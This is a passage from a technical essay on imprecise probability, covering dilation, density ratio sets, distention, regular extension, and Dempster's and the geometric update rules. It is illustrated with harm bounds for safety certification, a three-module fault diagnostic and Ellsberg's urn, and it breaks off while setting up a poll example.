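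Pelessoni and Vicig extend the result to the rest of their main family, provided that each outcome has positive lower probability both jointly with A and jointly with not-A. They also show that if R makes A independent of every outcome, every way of merging the outcomes dilates A, except merging them all. For instance, if the inspector reported only whether the serial number is odd or even, the harm bound would still rise, but to 0.0208 instead of 0.91.

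More detailed evidence can prevent dilation if one of its possible results settles whether the event occurs. That result collapses the interval to 0 or 1, so the new interval cannot contain the old one unless the event was already certain or impossible. Preventing dilation this way doesn't help if the remaining results still raise the bound on the probability of harm.

### Density ratio sets are immune

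A *density ratio set* contains all distributions whose relative odds between any two states differ from R's by at most a factor of k. If R makes one state twice as likely as another and k = 10, distributions in the set can make the first state anywhere from one fifth to twenty times as likely as the second.

The bounds are easiest to write as odds, the probability that an event A occurs divided by the probability that it does not. The upper odds of A are k times its reference odds, and the lower odds are its reference odds divided by k. A harm with reference probability 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999, so with k = 10 its probability lies between about 0.0001 and 0.0099. After evidence B, the same rule applies to the reference odds given B. Irrelevant evidence does not change the reference odds, so the interval stays the same.

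Relevant evidence cannot dilate the interval either. For a partition B₁, …, Bₙ,

$$k\,\frac{R(A)}{R(\text{not }A)}=\sum_i R(B_i\mid \text{not }A)\; k\,\frac{R(A\cap B_i)}{R(\text{not }A\cap B_i)}$$

The left side is the upper odds before the evidence, and the sum is a weighted average of the upper odds afterwards. Dividing by k instead of multiplying gives the same equation for the lower odds. So if one result moves either end of the interval outward, another must move that end inward, which rules out dilation. The harm bound also can't rise after both results, as it did with the weak alarm. With a density ratio set and k = 10, silence from that alarm lowers the harm bound from 0.0099 to 0.0052.

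The following table gives the harm bound for four kinds of set, all with a reference probability of 0.001.

| Credal set | Before the evidence | After a fair coin toss | After silence from the strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.01 | 0.01099 | 0.0208 | 0.0102 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.0102 |
| Pari-mutuel, δ = 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.00122 | 0.00011 |
| Density ratio, k = 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |

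More general versions also do not dilate. *Density Ratio Class Models and Imprecision* (Walter, 2014) describes sets with a lower and an upper density function, where a distribution belongs if some multiple of its density fits between the two. Updating produces another set of the same kind, and the averaging argument still applies. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) uses such sets for priors and combines them with neural networks to find the range of posterior conclusions.

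### The price of immunity

In the simple density ratio set, the upper odds are always k² times the lower odds. With k = 10, they differ by a factor of 100 however much evidence comes in. Good results can move both ends towards zero, so the interval looks narrow as a range of probabilities, but the relative disagreement stays the same. After silence from the strong alarm, for example, the interval runs from 0.00001 to 0.001.

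The density ratio set also makes familiar probabilities uncertain. With k = 10, a coin that is fair under R lands heads with probability between 1/11 and 10/11. Someone who knows that the coin is fair would have to add that as a separate restriction, and the result would no longer be a density ratio set. The previous section's theorem about coin flips can therefore apply to sets that were immune to dilation before the coin was added.

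For safety, I think the most serious drawback of the density ratio set is that it relies on the reference distribution R being right about rare events. If R gives some accident a probability of one in a million, the harm bound is about one in a hundred thousand. A contamination set with ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.01, since the accident could belong to the part that the risk model missed. If R gives the accident probability zero, so does every member of the density ratio set. An engineer who mainly worries about unmodelled hazards would avoid dilation by leaving out the distributions that represent those hazards.

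### How far the immunity theorem reaches

Theorem 4.1 in Seidenfeld and Wasserman's 1993 paper applies to closed, convex sets around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Each set must also treat all parts of the interval alike, so if it contains one density, it contains every other density with the same heights in a different arrangement. Such a set is immune to dilation if and only if it is a density ratio set for some k.

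Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that whether a credal set dilates depends on its shape, not its size. A fixed allowance of ε becomes a larger share of the remaining probability when evidence rules out most of the possibilities, but a limit on probability ratios stays the same.

The theorem applies only to sets that meet the symmetry requirement. It does not cover an engineer who doubts the model's account of fires more than its account of floods, because that engineer needs a set that treats them differently. Sets of other shapes can also be immune to dilation, including one with two distributions on four states that appears below. As with the theorem about coin flips, the events that dilate may not include the harm in a certificate.

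An example from Wasserman and Seidenfeld shows how limited dilation can be. An expert divides the possible values of a success rate into ten equal ranges and gives each a probability of 0.1, but has no opinion about how the probability is spread within a range. After one trial, the probability of the range from 0.4 to 0.5 dilates from exactly 0.1 to between 0.074 and 0.109 if the trial is a success, and to between 0.093 and 0.130 if it is a failure. The probability of the range from 0.5 to 0.6 also dilates, but those of the other eight do not. For instance, the probability that the rate is below 0.1 falls to at most 0.022 after a success and rises to at least 0.167 after a failure. With more and narrower ranges, the dilated part of the scale shrinks towards zero.

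### Distention: when the whole set spreads out

Dilation concerns a single event, but a certificate might cover a long list of harms. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen examine a related effect for the whole set. They measure the width of the widest interval that the set gives to any event, which is the largest difference between any two members' probabilities for the same event. *Distention* occurs when this width increases under every outcome of a partition.

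Stewart and Nielsen are motivated by a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which says that under certain conditions, people who start with different probabilities almost surely come to agree as they share more evidence. Writers have often presented dilation as the opposite of this process. They object that Blackwell and Dubins measured disagreement over all events together, so the short-run opposite of agreement is distention rather than dilation.

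Neither dilation nor distention implies the other. In the earlier example of an event E that occurs when a coin toss matches an uncertain event G, the probability of E goes from exactly 1/2 to between 0.1 and 0.9 after the toss. But G already had an interval of width 0.8, and the widest interval after the toss also has width 0.8, so E dilates without the set distending.

The reverse happens with these two distributions:

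| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second distribution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two distributions over the four states differ by at most 0.1 in the probability they give any event. Learning that the true state is one of the first two raises this maximum to 0.167, and learning that it is one of the last two raises it to 0.107. The set therefore distends, yet no partition of the four states dilates any event. Adding all the weighted averages of the two distributions to the set doesn't change this.

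A contamination set distends whenever every outcome has a reference probability below 1 and leaves at least two states open. This is because the width of its widest interval equals the share of the unknown part, which is ε before the evidence and larger afterwards. The simple density ratio set never distends. Its widest interval belongs to the event whose reference probability is closest to 1/2. For the set to distend, every outcome would need an event whose reference probability, given that outcome, is closer to 1/2 than any event's was before. Combining those events across the outcomes would then give an event that was already that close to 1/2 before the evidence, which is a contradiction.

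Stewart and Nielsen warn against drawing general lessons from one measure of uncertainty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and in the four-state example the divergence of the first distribution from the second falls whichever outcome is observed.

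## Generalized Bayes and regular extension: updating every distribution in the set

All the calculations so far have used the generalized Bayes rule, which updates each distribution in the credal set separately. Walley wrote this rule as a single equation that also applies to quantities other than probabilities, such as the number of people injured in an accident. The equation helps explain what goes wrong when a distribution in the set assigns the evidence probability zero.

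Let f be the quantity and B the evidence. Each member of the credal set gives f an expected value, and the smallest of these is the *lower expectation* of f, written $\underline{E}(f)$. Let $\mathbf{1}_B$ be 1 if B occurs and 0 if it does not. The updated lower value of f is the number μ for which

$$\underline{E}\big(\mathbf{1}_B\,(f-\mu)\big)=0$$

In words, the lower expectation of f − μ, counted only where B holds, is zero. Under a single member P, the expectation of the expression in brackets is

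$$P(B)\,\big(E_P(f\mid B)-\mu\big)$$

If P(B) is positive, this is above zero when P's updated expectation of f is greater than μ, and below zero when it is less than μ. The smallest value across the set is therefore zero exactly when μ equals the lowest updated expectation. For the probability of an event, f is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

The earlier example, in which engineers put the probability of a component failure between 0.2 and 0.6, provides a check. Suppose the inspection raises an alarm. Trying μ = 0.5 gives a lower expectation of 0.05, so 0.5 is too low, and trying μ = 0.8 gives −0.028, so 0.8 is too high. The lower expectation reaches zero at about μ = 0.69, which matches the earlier table. Because the lower expectation always falls as μ rises, a computer can find this value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

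### Bets that may be called off

The argument for the equation comes from betting. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, describe the lower expectation of f as the highest price someone is disposed to pay for f, and the upper expectation as the lowest price they are disposed to sell it for. They have no preference at prices between the two. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, gives the example of a ticket that pays a dollar if a die lands on six, when nobody knows which of several dice will be rolled. A cautious trader would base the buying price on the die least likely to land on six and the selling price on the die most likely to.

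Suppose someone agrees to buy f at price μ, with the sale cancelled and the money returned if B does not occur. The gain from this called-off bet is $\mathbf{1}_B(f-\mu)$, the expression in Walley's equation. Someone willing to agree to this in advance should also be willing to pay μ for f on learning that B has occurred, since the two deals then have the same consequences. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) bases its updating rule on this principle. The rule requires that, after B, a person accept at least every bet whose called-off version was already acceptable.

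For a single distribution, the principle leads to Bayes' rule. A called-off bet on A at price μ pays the same as buying one ticket on "A and B" and selling μ tickets on B. This combination has zero expected value only when μ = P(A ∩ B)/P(B). Anyone who picks a different μ puts two prices on the same payoff, and an opponent can profit from the difference whatever happens. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2016), in *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*, give the general requirement, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, that no finite combination of conditional bets may lose money in every case where at least one of them is not called off.

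With a credal set, the package of two tickets needs its own price. Adding the tickets' separate worst-case prices can be too pessimistic, because the two worst cases may come from different distributions in the set.

### A formula for 2-monotone bounds

For some credal sets, the bounds on a few events are enough to calculate the update. A lower probability is *2-monotone* if, for all events A and C,

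$$\underline{P}(A\cup C)\ \ge\ \underline{P}(A)+\underline{P}(C)-\underline{P}(A\cap C)$$

An ordinary probability satisfies this with equality. Contamination sets are 2-monotone, but the set for Walley's two coins with an unknown link is not. Each coin has probability 1/2 of heads, and the lower probability of two heads is 0, so the inequality would require "at least one head" to have lower probability 1. Its lower probability is only 1/2, because the coins might always match.

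If the lower probability is 2-monotone and the credal set contains every distribution compatible with it, the generalized Bayes rule gives

$$\underline{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{\underline{P}(A\cap B)}{\underline{P}(A\cap B)+\overline{P}(\text{not }A\cap B)},\qquad \overline{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{\overline{P}(A\cap B)}{\overline{P}(A\cap B)+\underline{P}(\text{not }A\cap B)}$$

Smets (2013), in *About Updating*, credits these formulas to Dempster, Fagin and Halpern, Jaffray, and Zhang. The updated probability of A is lowest when "A and B" is as improbable as possible and "B without A" is as probable as possible. In a set of this kind, a single distribution meets both conditions.

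The requirement that the set contain every distribution compatible with the bounds is easy to overlook. Suppose an alarm has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and engineers know that exactly 20 percent of alarms precede a harm. After an alarm, the probability of harm is 0.2 under every distribution in the set. But "harm and alarm" has bounds of 0.02 and 0.1, and "alarm without harm" has bounds of 0.08 and 0.4. Putting these into the formulas gives an interval of about 0.05 to 0.56, because the formulas use only the bounds, which don't include the 20 percent figure.

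The same loss can build up over several updates if someone stores only the bounds and reapplies the formulas each time. Gong and Meng cite a result of Wasserman and Kadane that 2-monotone bounds remain 2-monotone after updating, so the formulas can be reapplied, but the resulting interval may be too wide. Suppose a machine has one of four faults. The second and third each have probability 0.25, and the first and fourth share the remaining 0.5 in an unknown proportion. One inspection rules out the fourth fault and a later one rules out the first. After both inspections, the second fault has probability exactly 0.5, since it was always as likely as the third. Someone who stored only the bounds after the first inspection would get an interval of 1/3 to 2/3.

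Keeping the whole set need not take much computation. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) study these updates in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* using domain theory, the mathematics of computing with partial information. When the credal set consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions, it is enough to update those distributions and compare the results, because updating a mixture gives a weighted average of its updated components.

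One of their examples is a medical test for a disease that affects between 1 and 5 percent of patients. The test detects between 85 and 95 percent of cases and gives a false positive for between 1 and 10 percent of healthy people. If every combination of these values is possible, a positive result puts the probability of disease between 7.9 and 83.3 percent. Using the midpoints would give 33.6 percent and hide the spread. A negative result narrows the interval to about 0.05 to 0.9 percent, so the test does not dilate the probability of disease, even though a positive result greatly widens the interval.

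In this framework, neither removing distributions from the credal set nor describing the events more sharply can widen an interval. Learning that B occurred can still cause dilation, because it keeps all the distributions and changes the probabilities that each one gives. The framework requires every distribution in the set to give B a positive probability.

### Evidence with lower probability zero

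If a distribution in the credal set gives B probability 0, updating it by Bayes' rule requires dividing 0 by 0. For example, a credal set might consist of two distributions, P₁ and P₂, and their mixtures. P₁ gives B probability 0, while P₂ gives B probability 0.1 and harm probability 0.02 if B occurs. If harm is impossible without B, the probability of harm is initially between 0 and 0.002.

Under P₁, the expectation in Walley's equation is zero for every μ. The lower expectation across the set can therefore never be positive, and it equals zero for every μ up to 0.02. The equation no longer has a unique solution. There are two standard ways to choose an answer:

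- *Natural extension* makes the weakest coherent update, meaning the most cautious one that is consistent with the original prices. When B has lower probability zero, the result is vacuous: f could be anything from its smallest to its largest value within B. Here, the interval for harm is 0 to 1.
- *Regular extension* takes the largest μ for which the lower expectation is at least zero, as long as some member gives B positive probability. This amounts to discarding the members that give B probability zero and updating the rest. Here, P₂ and every mixture that includes it give 0.02, so the updated probability of harm is exactly 0.02.

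*An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (2012) explains that every coherent update lies between these two. The two agree when B's lower probability is positive, and also when its upper probability is zero, in which case both are vacuous.

The choice depends partly on what the credal set means. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a "sensitivity analysis" interpretation, in which one ideal distribution is correct and the set contains the candidates. On this view, observing B refutes P₁, and it would be odd to let a refuted candidate make the answer vacuous. Natural extension is easier to defend if the set only records someone's betting prices, because a cautious trader might not want to rely on a called-off bet whose lower expectation is exactly zero.

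Regular extension can also give a vacuous answer. In De Cooman and Zaffalon's opening example, a perfectly accurate test detects a disease that affects 1 percent of patients, but one patient's result is missing. If nobody knows why results go missing, the credal set includes a mechanism that loses only positive results, one that loses only negative results, and one that loses none. Because of the last mechanism, a missing result has lower probability zero. Regular extension discards that mechanism but keeps the other two, so the patient's probability of disease still ranges from 0 to 1.

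Some knowledge of why results are missing narrows the bounds a great deal. If the test loses between 1 and 5 percent of positive results and between 1 and 5 percent of negative ones, a missing result has positive probability under every distribution in the set. The probability of disease given a missing result is then between about 0.2 and 4.8 percent. Similarly, when a safety sensor stops transmitting, the bounds on the probability of harm depend on what engineers know about why sensors stop.

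Regular extension does not prevent dilation either. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman in which a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Because nothing is known about the fight or its relation to the coin, this report has lower probability zero. Regular extension updates only the distributions in the set that give the report positive probability. This leaves the boxer's chance of winning vacuous and widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1. A report that the two results did not match would have the same effect.

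Exact measurements raise a further problem, since a continuous distribution gives every value probability zero. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) uses the example of two quantities with a joint normal distribution. Once the exact value of one is known, the usual calculation gives a normal distribution for the other, but natural extension gives a vacuous answer. Regular extension does too, because no distribution in the set gives the evidence positive probability. The usual calculation depends on the density function, which contains more information than the probabilities of the events.

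Another approach is to treat conditional probabilities as basic and specify them even for evidence of probability zero. Petturiti and Vantaggi study these *full conditional probabilities*. A prior and a statistical model can always be extended to a full conditional probability, but usually in more than one way, so updating can produce an interval even when the prior is precise. For a real instrument, it is often simpler to condition on the rounded reading, such as "between 20.1 and 20.2 degrees", which normally has positive probability.

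### How one improbable member can raise the harm bound to 1

In the example with P₁ and P₂, regular extension gave an updated probability of harm of 0.02. We can add a third distribution, P₃, which gives B a probability of one in a billion and makes harm certain if B occurs. The table shows the updated probability of harm for different credal sets.

| Distributions that generate the set | Natural extension | Regular extension |
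|---|---|---|
| P₁ and P₂ | 0 to 1 | exactly 0.02 |
| P₁, P₂ and P₃ | 0 to 1 | 0.02 to 1 |
| P₂ and P₃ | 0.02 to 1 | 0.02 to 1 |

Adding P₃ does not change the original interval for any event. Harm still has a probability between 0 and 0.002, and B still has a probability between 0 and 0.1. P₃ also differs from P₁ by at most one in a billion on any event. Yet the upper bound on the probability of harm given B rises from 0.02 to 1. A certificate based on regular extension can therefore depend on whether an engineer wrote "impossible" or "one in a billion" for an event that nobody expected.

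The last row shows that the jump can also occur under the generalized Bayes rule. Without P₁, every member gives B positive probability, so the two methods agree, but the upper bound is still 1. The generalized Bayes rule treats P₂ and P₃ equally even though the observed evidence was a hundred million times more probable under P₂. An ordinary Bayesian who initially gave P₂ and P₃ equal weight would now put the probability of harm at almost exactly 0.02. A mixture of the two would give a probability above 1/2 only if the initial weight on P₂ were below about one in a hundred million.

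Such extreme mixtures may not belong in the credal set, but excluding them requires a reason. They might represent a real possibility, such as a failure that almost never happens but is always fatal when it does. The rule gives the same result whether P₃ represents such a failure or the engineer included it only to be thorough.

Rare evidence can have nearly the same effect even when every distribution in the set gives it a probability far above one in a billion. In the contamination set with ε = 0.01, reading three irrelevant digits of a serial number raised the upper bound on the probability of harm to 0.91.

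Direct knowledge about what follows the rare event is the most useful protection. Suppose tests show that at most 5 percent of tripped breakers lead to harm, and the engineers impose that limit on every distribution in the set that gives a trip positive probability. Under regular extension, the upper bound on the probability of harm after a trip is then at most 0.05, however improbable the trip was. More data on how often breakers trip would not secure this limit if the set still allowed every trip to be harmful.

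### Conditioning as belief revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed the standard postulates of *belief revision*, which describe when new information should make someone give up old beliefs. Two of these postulates require that if new information is consistent with a person's beliefs, the person keeps all those beliefs and simply adds the new information and its consequences. Coussement and colleagues show that conditioning satisfies both postulates in classical logic and for precise conditional probabilities, but can violate them when probabilities are imprecise. They attribute the violations to the loss of precision that occurs in dilation.

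Their counterexample has four outcomes, which could represent sound and defective parts from a morning and an evening shift. An inspector is willing to bet at even odds that a part is sound and knows nothing else, so the probability that it is sound is between 0.5 and 1. The inspector then learns that the part came from the morning shift. Under the postulates, the inspector should still accept the even bet, because this doesn't contradict anything the inspector believed.

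But a high overall proportion of sound parts does not constrain the proportion among morning parts. The evening shift could have made all the sound parts and the morning shift all the defective ones. A bet on soundness that applied only to morning parts was never acceptable, so the updated interval is 0 to 1. The interval is also 0 to 1 if the part came from the evening shift, which makes this a case of dilation. Coussement and colleagues point out that "morning" has lower probability zero in their example, but the interval would still widen to 0 to 1 if each shift were known to make exactly half the parts.

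I think this is a good reason to reject the two postulates for credal sets. They would require the inspector to conclude that at least half the morning's parts are sound, and nothing the inspector knows supports that conclusion.

### No contraction and no sure loss

The generalized Bayes rule does offer some guarantees. The law of total probability has already ruled out contraction, and Gong and Meng use it to prove a slightly stronger result. Let P* be a member that gives A its original lower probability. Then

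$$\underline{P}(A)=\sum_i P^*(A\mid B_i)\,P^*(B_i)\ \ge\ \sum_i \underline{P}(A\mid B_i)\,P^*(B_i)\ \ge\ \min_i \underline{P}(A\mid B_i)$$

The first inequality holds because no member's updated probability is below the updated lower probability. The second holds because an average is at least as large as the smallest value in it. So at least one outcome does not raise the lower probability of A. By the same argument, at least one outcome does not reduce the upper probability.

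These two facts also rule out *sure loss*, where, whatever the outcome, the updated interval lies entirely above the original one, or, whatever the outcome, entirely below it. Regular extension has the same guarantees because outcomes with probability zero under P* add nothing to the sum.

This means that no test is certain to lower the harm bound. If the bound is 0.012 and the threshold for certification is 0.01, at least one possible result of any proposed test will leave the bound at 0.012 or higher, so an engineer cannot design a test that guarantees certification.

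### Why a vacuous interval stays vacuous

Gong and Meng also prove that if A starts with the vacuous interval, it keeps that interval after any evidence B with positive lower probability. A closed credal set with this interval has a member that gives A probability 0 and another that gives A probability 1. Both members give B positive probability, so conditioning them on B leaves their probabilities for A unchanged.

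Leaving out those two extreme members does not solve the problem. Suppose the engineers allow every probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, and ten independent inspections all raise an alarm. Each alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 9, so all ten multiply them by about 3.5 billion. But the set contains starting odds of one in a trillion trillion, which remain tiny after that increase. For any number of alarms, the set contains starting odds low enough to stay tiny.

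Statisticians who want to start from complete ignorance therefore need another approach. Martin says that vacuous prior information rules out proper Bayesian inference, and instead derives upper and lower probabilities from the data without updating a prior. Statisticians can still learn from data using the near-ignorant sets of priors for failure rates, even though these start with a vacuous interval for the next trial, because the theorem does not cover evidence with lower probability zero.

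Gong and Meng find it troubling that none of the three updating rules they study can both avoid sure loss and learn from ignorance, since these requirements are so basic. The generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule cannot narrow a vacuous interval. Dempster's rule can, but it can also lead to sure loss.

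## Dempster's rule and the geometric rule: narrower intervals and their price

Updating every member of a credal set can give very wide intervals, because a member that assigned the evidence a probability near zero counts as much as one that assigned it a high probability. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule give narrower intervals by using only part of the set. But both can move the probability of an event in a direction that anyone could have predicted before seeing the evidence.

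### Probability assigned to sets of states

In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. One way to record this is to assign 1/3 to the set {red} and 2/3 to the set {blue, yellow}, without dividing the 2/3 between the two colours. Such an assignment is a *mass function*, written m. Its values are never negative, they add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. It gives every event A the bounds

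$$\underline{P}(A)=\sum_{C\subseteq A} m(C),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\sum_{C\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(C)$$

The lower probability of A is the total mass of the sets that lie inside A, and the upper probability is the total mass of the sets that overlap A. The set {blue, yellow} overlaps {blue} but does not lie inside it, so blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, as before. A lower probability that comes from a mass function is called a *belief function*.

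Arthur Dempster introduced the idea in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, explains Dempster's version using two related questions, with precise probabilities available for the answers to only one. Suppose a controller displays fault codes, and each code fits several possible causes. If engineers know how often each code appears, the probability of a code becomes the mass of the set of causes that fit it.

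Contamination sets also have this form. Each state gets mass 1 − ε times its reference probability, and the set of all states gets the remaining ε. Every belief function is 2-monotone. The probability bounds for Walley's two coins with an unknown link are not 2-monotone, so no mass function can represent them. Gong and Meng, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, note that belief functions often cannot express knowledge about conditional probabilities.

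### Keeping the sets that overlap the evidence, or only those inside it

Dempster's rule divides upper probabilities, and the geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, divides lower ones:

$$\overline{P}_D(A\mid B)=\frac{\overline{P}(A\cap B)}{\overline{P}(B)},\qquad \underline{P}_G(A\mid B)=\frac{\underline{P}(A\cap B)}{\underline{P}(B)}$$

The other end of each interval comes from applying the same formula to "not A" and subtracting the result from 1. Dempster's rule requires the evidence to have positive upper probability, and the geometric rule requires it to have positive lower probability.

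Dempster's rule keeps the mass of every set that overlaps B, trims each set to the part inside B, and rescales the masses to add up to 1. Gong and Meng compare this to a cookie cutter in the shape of B. The geometric rule keeps only the masses of sets that lie entirely inside B, then rescales them.

Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and reveals that it is not yellow. Dempster's rule reduces {blue, yellow} to {blue}, with its mass of 2/3 unchanged. The geometric rule discards {blue, yellow} because it contains yellow, which the evidence rules out, so only {red} remains.

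| Rule | Probability of red after "not yellow" | Urn contents that give this result |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 1/3 to 1 | Any possible contents |
| Dempster's | exactly 1/3 | 30 red, 60 blue |
| Geometric | exactly 1 | 30 red, 60 yellow |

Moral (2013), in *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities*, uses a similar urn to object to Dempster's rule. The rule gives the same answer whether we learn that one marble is not yellow or that the urn contains no yellow marbles, although the second fact is much stronger.

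Both rules do simplify repeated updating. Updating on B and then on C gives the same result as updating once on "B and C", because the denominator from the first step cancels. It is therefore enough to store only the bounds between steps. In the earlier example of a machine with four possible faults, both rules give the second fault its correct probability of 0.5 after the two inspections, which the generalized Bayes formulas could not do from stored bounds.

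### The maximum-likelihood update

A marble is most likely to be "not yellow" if the urn has no yellow marbles, which is the case Dempster's rule selected, and least likely if it has no blue ones, which is the case the geometric rule selected. *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) shows that this pattern is general when the lower probability is 2-monotone and the credal set contains every distribution compatible with it. Under these conditions, Dempster's rule is equivalent to keeping only the members of the set that gave the evidence its highest probability and updating them by Bayes' rule. The geometric rule does the same with the members that gave the evidence its lowest probability.

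This works because "A and B" is part of B, and in a set of this kind one member can assign both events their upper probabilities at once. That member's updated probability for A is the upper probability of "A and B" divided by that of B, and it is the highest among the members that assign B its upper probability.

The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler called this the *maximum-likelihood update*. Working from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991), they found that it agrees with an update rule for non-additive probabilities wherever both theories apply. Augustin and Schollmeyer compare it to empirical Bayes methods, in which a statistician picks the prior that best predicts the data and then updates it on the same data. They suspect that the maximum-likelihood update overfits, since a single observation can eliminate almost the whole credal set.

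The maximum-likelihood update is not equivalent to Dempster's rule for the engineers who put the probability of a component failure between 0.2 and 0.6. After an alarm, the update keeps only the distribution of the most pessimistic engineer, who gave an alarm a probability of 0.58, and the probability of failure becomes about 0.93. Without an alarm, it keeps only the most optimistic engineer's distribution, and the probability becomes about 0.03. Dempster's rule gives a range of 0.86 to 0.93 after an alarm because it combines the pessimist's probability for an alarm with the optimist's probability for a false alarm. The two results differ because the engineers' set contains only distributions with the agreed alarm rates, not every distribution within the same bounds.

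### A fault in one of three modules

In a 1978 review of Shafer's book, the statistician Persi Diaconis questioned Dempster's rule with a puzzle about three condemned prisoners, one of whom has been chosen at random for parole. Prisoner A asks a guard who knows the outcome to name one of the other two who will be executed. The puzzle is whether the guard's answer should change A's estimate of being paroled.

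The same problem can arise in fault-finding. Suppose exactly one of three modules is faulty, and each is equally likely to be. An engineer worried about module 1 runs a diagnostic that identifies one of the other two as sound. If module 2 is faulty, the diagnostic must identify module 3, and if module 3 is faulty, it must identify module 2. If module 1 is faulty, it could identify either, and the probability δ that it identifies module 2 is unknown.

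The diagnostic names module 2 with probability δ/3 + 1/3, where the second term covers a fault in module 3. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{1 faulty}\mid \text{names 2})=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta},\qquad P(\text{1 faulty}\mid \text{names 3})=\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

| Value of δ | P(module 1 faulty) if it names module 2 | P(module 1 faulty) if it names module 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
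| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Since δ can be anything from 0 to 1, the generalized Bayes rule gives an interval of 0 to 1/2 whichever module the diagnostic names. The original probability was exactly 1/3, so this is strict dilation.

The other two rules use masses of 1/3 on each of three sets. One set contains the two states in which module 1 is faulty, since the diagnostic could then name either of the others. The other two sets contain one state each: "2 faulty, names 3" and "3 faulty, names 2". Suppose the diagnostic names module 2. Dempster's rule reduces the first set to "1 faulty, names 2" and keeps "3 faulty, names 2". These have equal mass, so module 1 is faulty with probability exactly 1/2. The geometric rule discards the whole first set because it includes "1 faulty, names 3", which the evidence rules out. Only "3 faulty, names 2" remains, so the probability that module 1 is faulty drops to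 0. If the diagnostic names module 3 instead, the two rules again give 1/2 and 0.

Gong and Meng trace each rule's answer to incompatible assumptions about δ. Dempster's answer is correct after "names 2" only if δ is 1, and after "names 3" only if δ is 0. The geometric rule's answer requires the opposite values. But δ describes how the diagnostic behaves when module 1 is faulty, so it has the same value whichever module the diagnostic names.

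The generalized Bayes intervals also take their two ends from different values of δ, and Gong and Meng call this overfitting too. No row of the table gives a probability of 1/2 after both results, even though both intervals include 1/2. Each interval is still correct by itself because it contains the right answer for every value of δ, while Dempster's 1/2 and the geometric rule's 0 are each right for only one value.

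Nothing in the problem's description supports setting δ to 1/2, although many people would assume that value. It leaves the probability of a fault in module 1 at 1/3. An engineer may be able to find δ by reading the diagnostic's code. If the program checks the modules in order and stops at the first sound one, δ is 1. The result "names 3" then proves that module 2 is faulty, because the program would otherwise have stopped there.

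Even the dilated interval can be enough to choose an action. After "names 2", module 3 is faulty with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is at least 1/2, while module 1 is faulty with probability at most 1/2. An engineer with one spare part should therefore replace module 3. At worst, the two modules are equally likely to be faulty, and the choice makes no difference. The same reasoning solves the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant does better by switching doors.

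### Sure loss

Both Dempster's rule and the geometric rule cause *sure loss* in this example. A partition B₁, …, Bₙ causes sure loss for A if one of these conditions holds for every outcome:

The name comes from betting. Suppose the engineer uses Dempster's rule and buys any ticket that costs less than its expected value. Before the diagnostic runs, module 1 is sound with probability 2/3, so the engineer pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if module 1 is sound. After it runs, the engineer puts the probability that module 1 is faulty at 1/2 and pays 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is faulty. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the engineer spends $1.05 to receive $1.00.

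The geometric rule leads to a larger loss. The engineer would pay 30 cents beforehand for the ticket on a fault and 95 cents afterwards for the ticket on a sound module, because the rule then treats module 1 as certainly sound. Together the two tickets cost $1.25 and pay out $1.

Sure loss matters even to someone who never bets. Under the geometric rule, the upper probability of a fault in module 1 falls from 1/3 to 0 whatever result the diagnostic gives. An engineer could rule out a fault in module 1 by running the diagnostic without looking at the result. The generalized Bayes rule does not allow this.

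Gong and Meng think that sure loss may be acceptable if the intervals are estimates of an unknown true probability, since two valid confidence intervals from the same study need not overlap. Many users of belief functions deny that they are bounds on probabilities at all. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote Shafer's warning that anyone who treats them as bounds and combines them by Dempster's rule is likely to get misleading results. Shafer's theory gives belief functions their own interpretation, and Dempster's rule is meant to be used with it. This defence does not apply to harm bounds, because they are by definition upper limits on the probabilities in a credal set.

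### When one rule dilates, the other contracts

Gong and Meng compare the three rules on a made-up poll from before the 2016 US presidential election. The poll asks people whether they intend to vote for Clinton or Trump, and whether they identify as Democrats or Republicans. Of those polled, 40 percent answer both questions, 20 percent name only a candidate, 20 percent name only a party, and 20 percent answer neither. Each group is evenly split among its possible answers.

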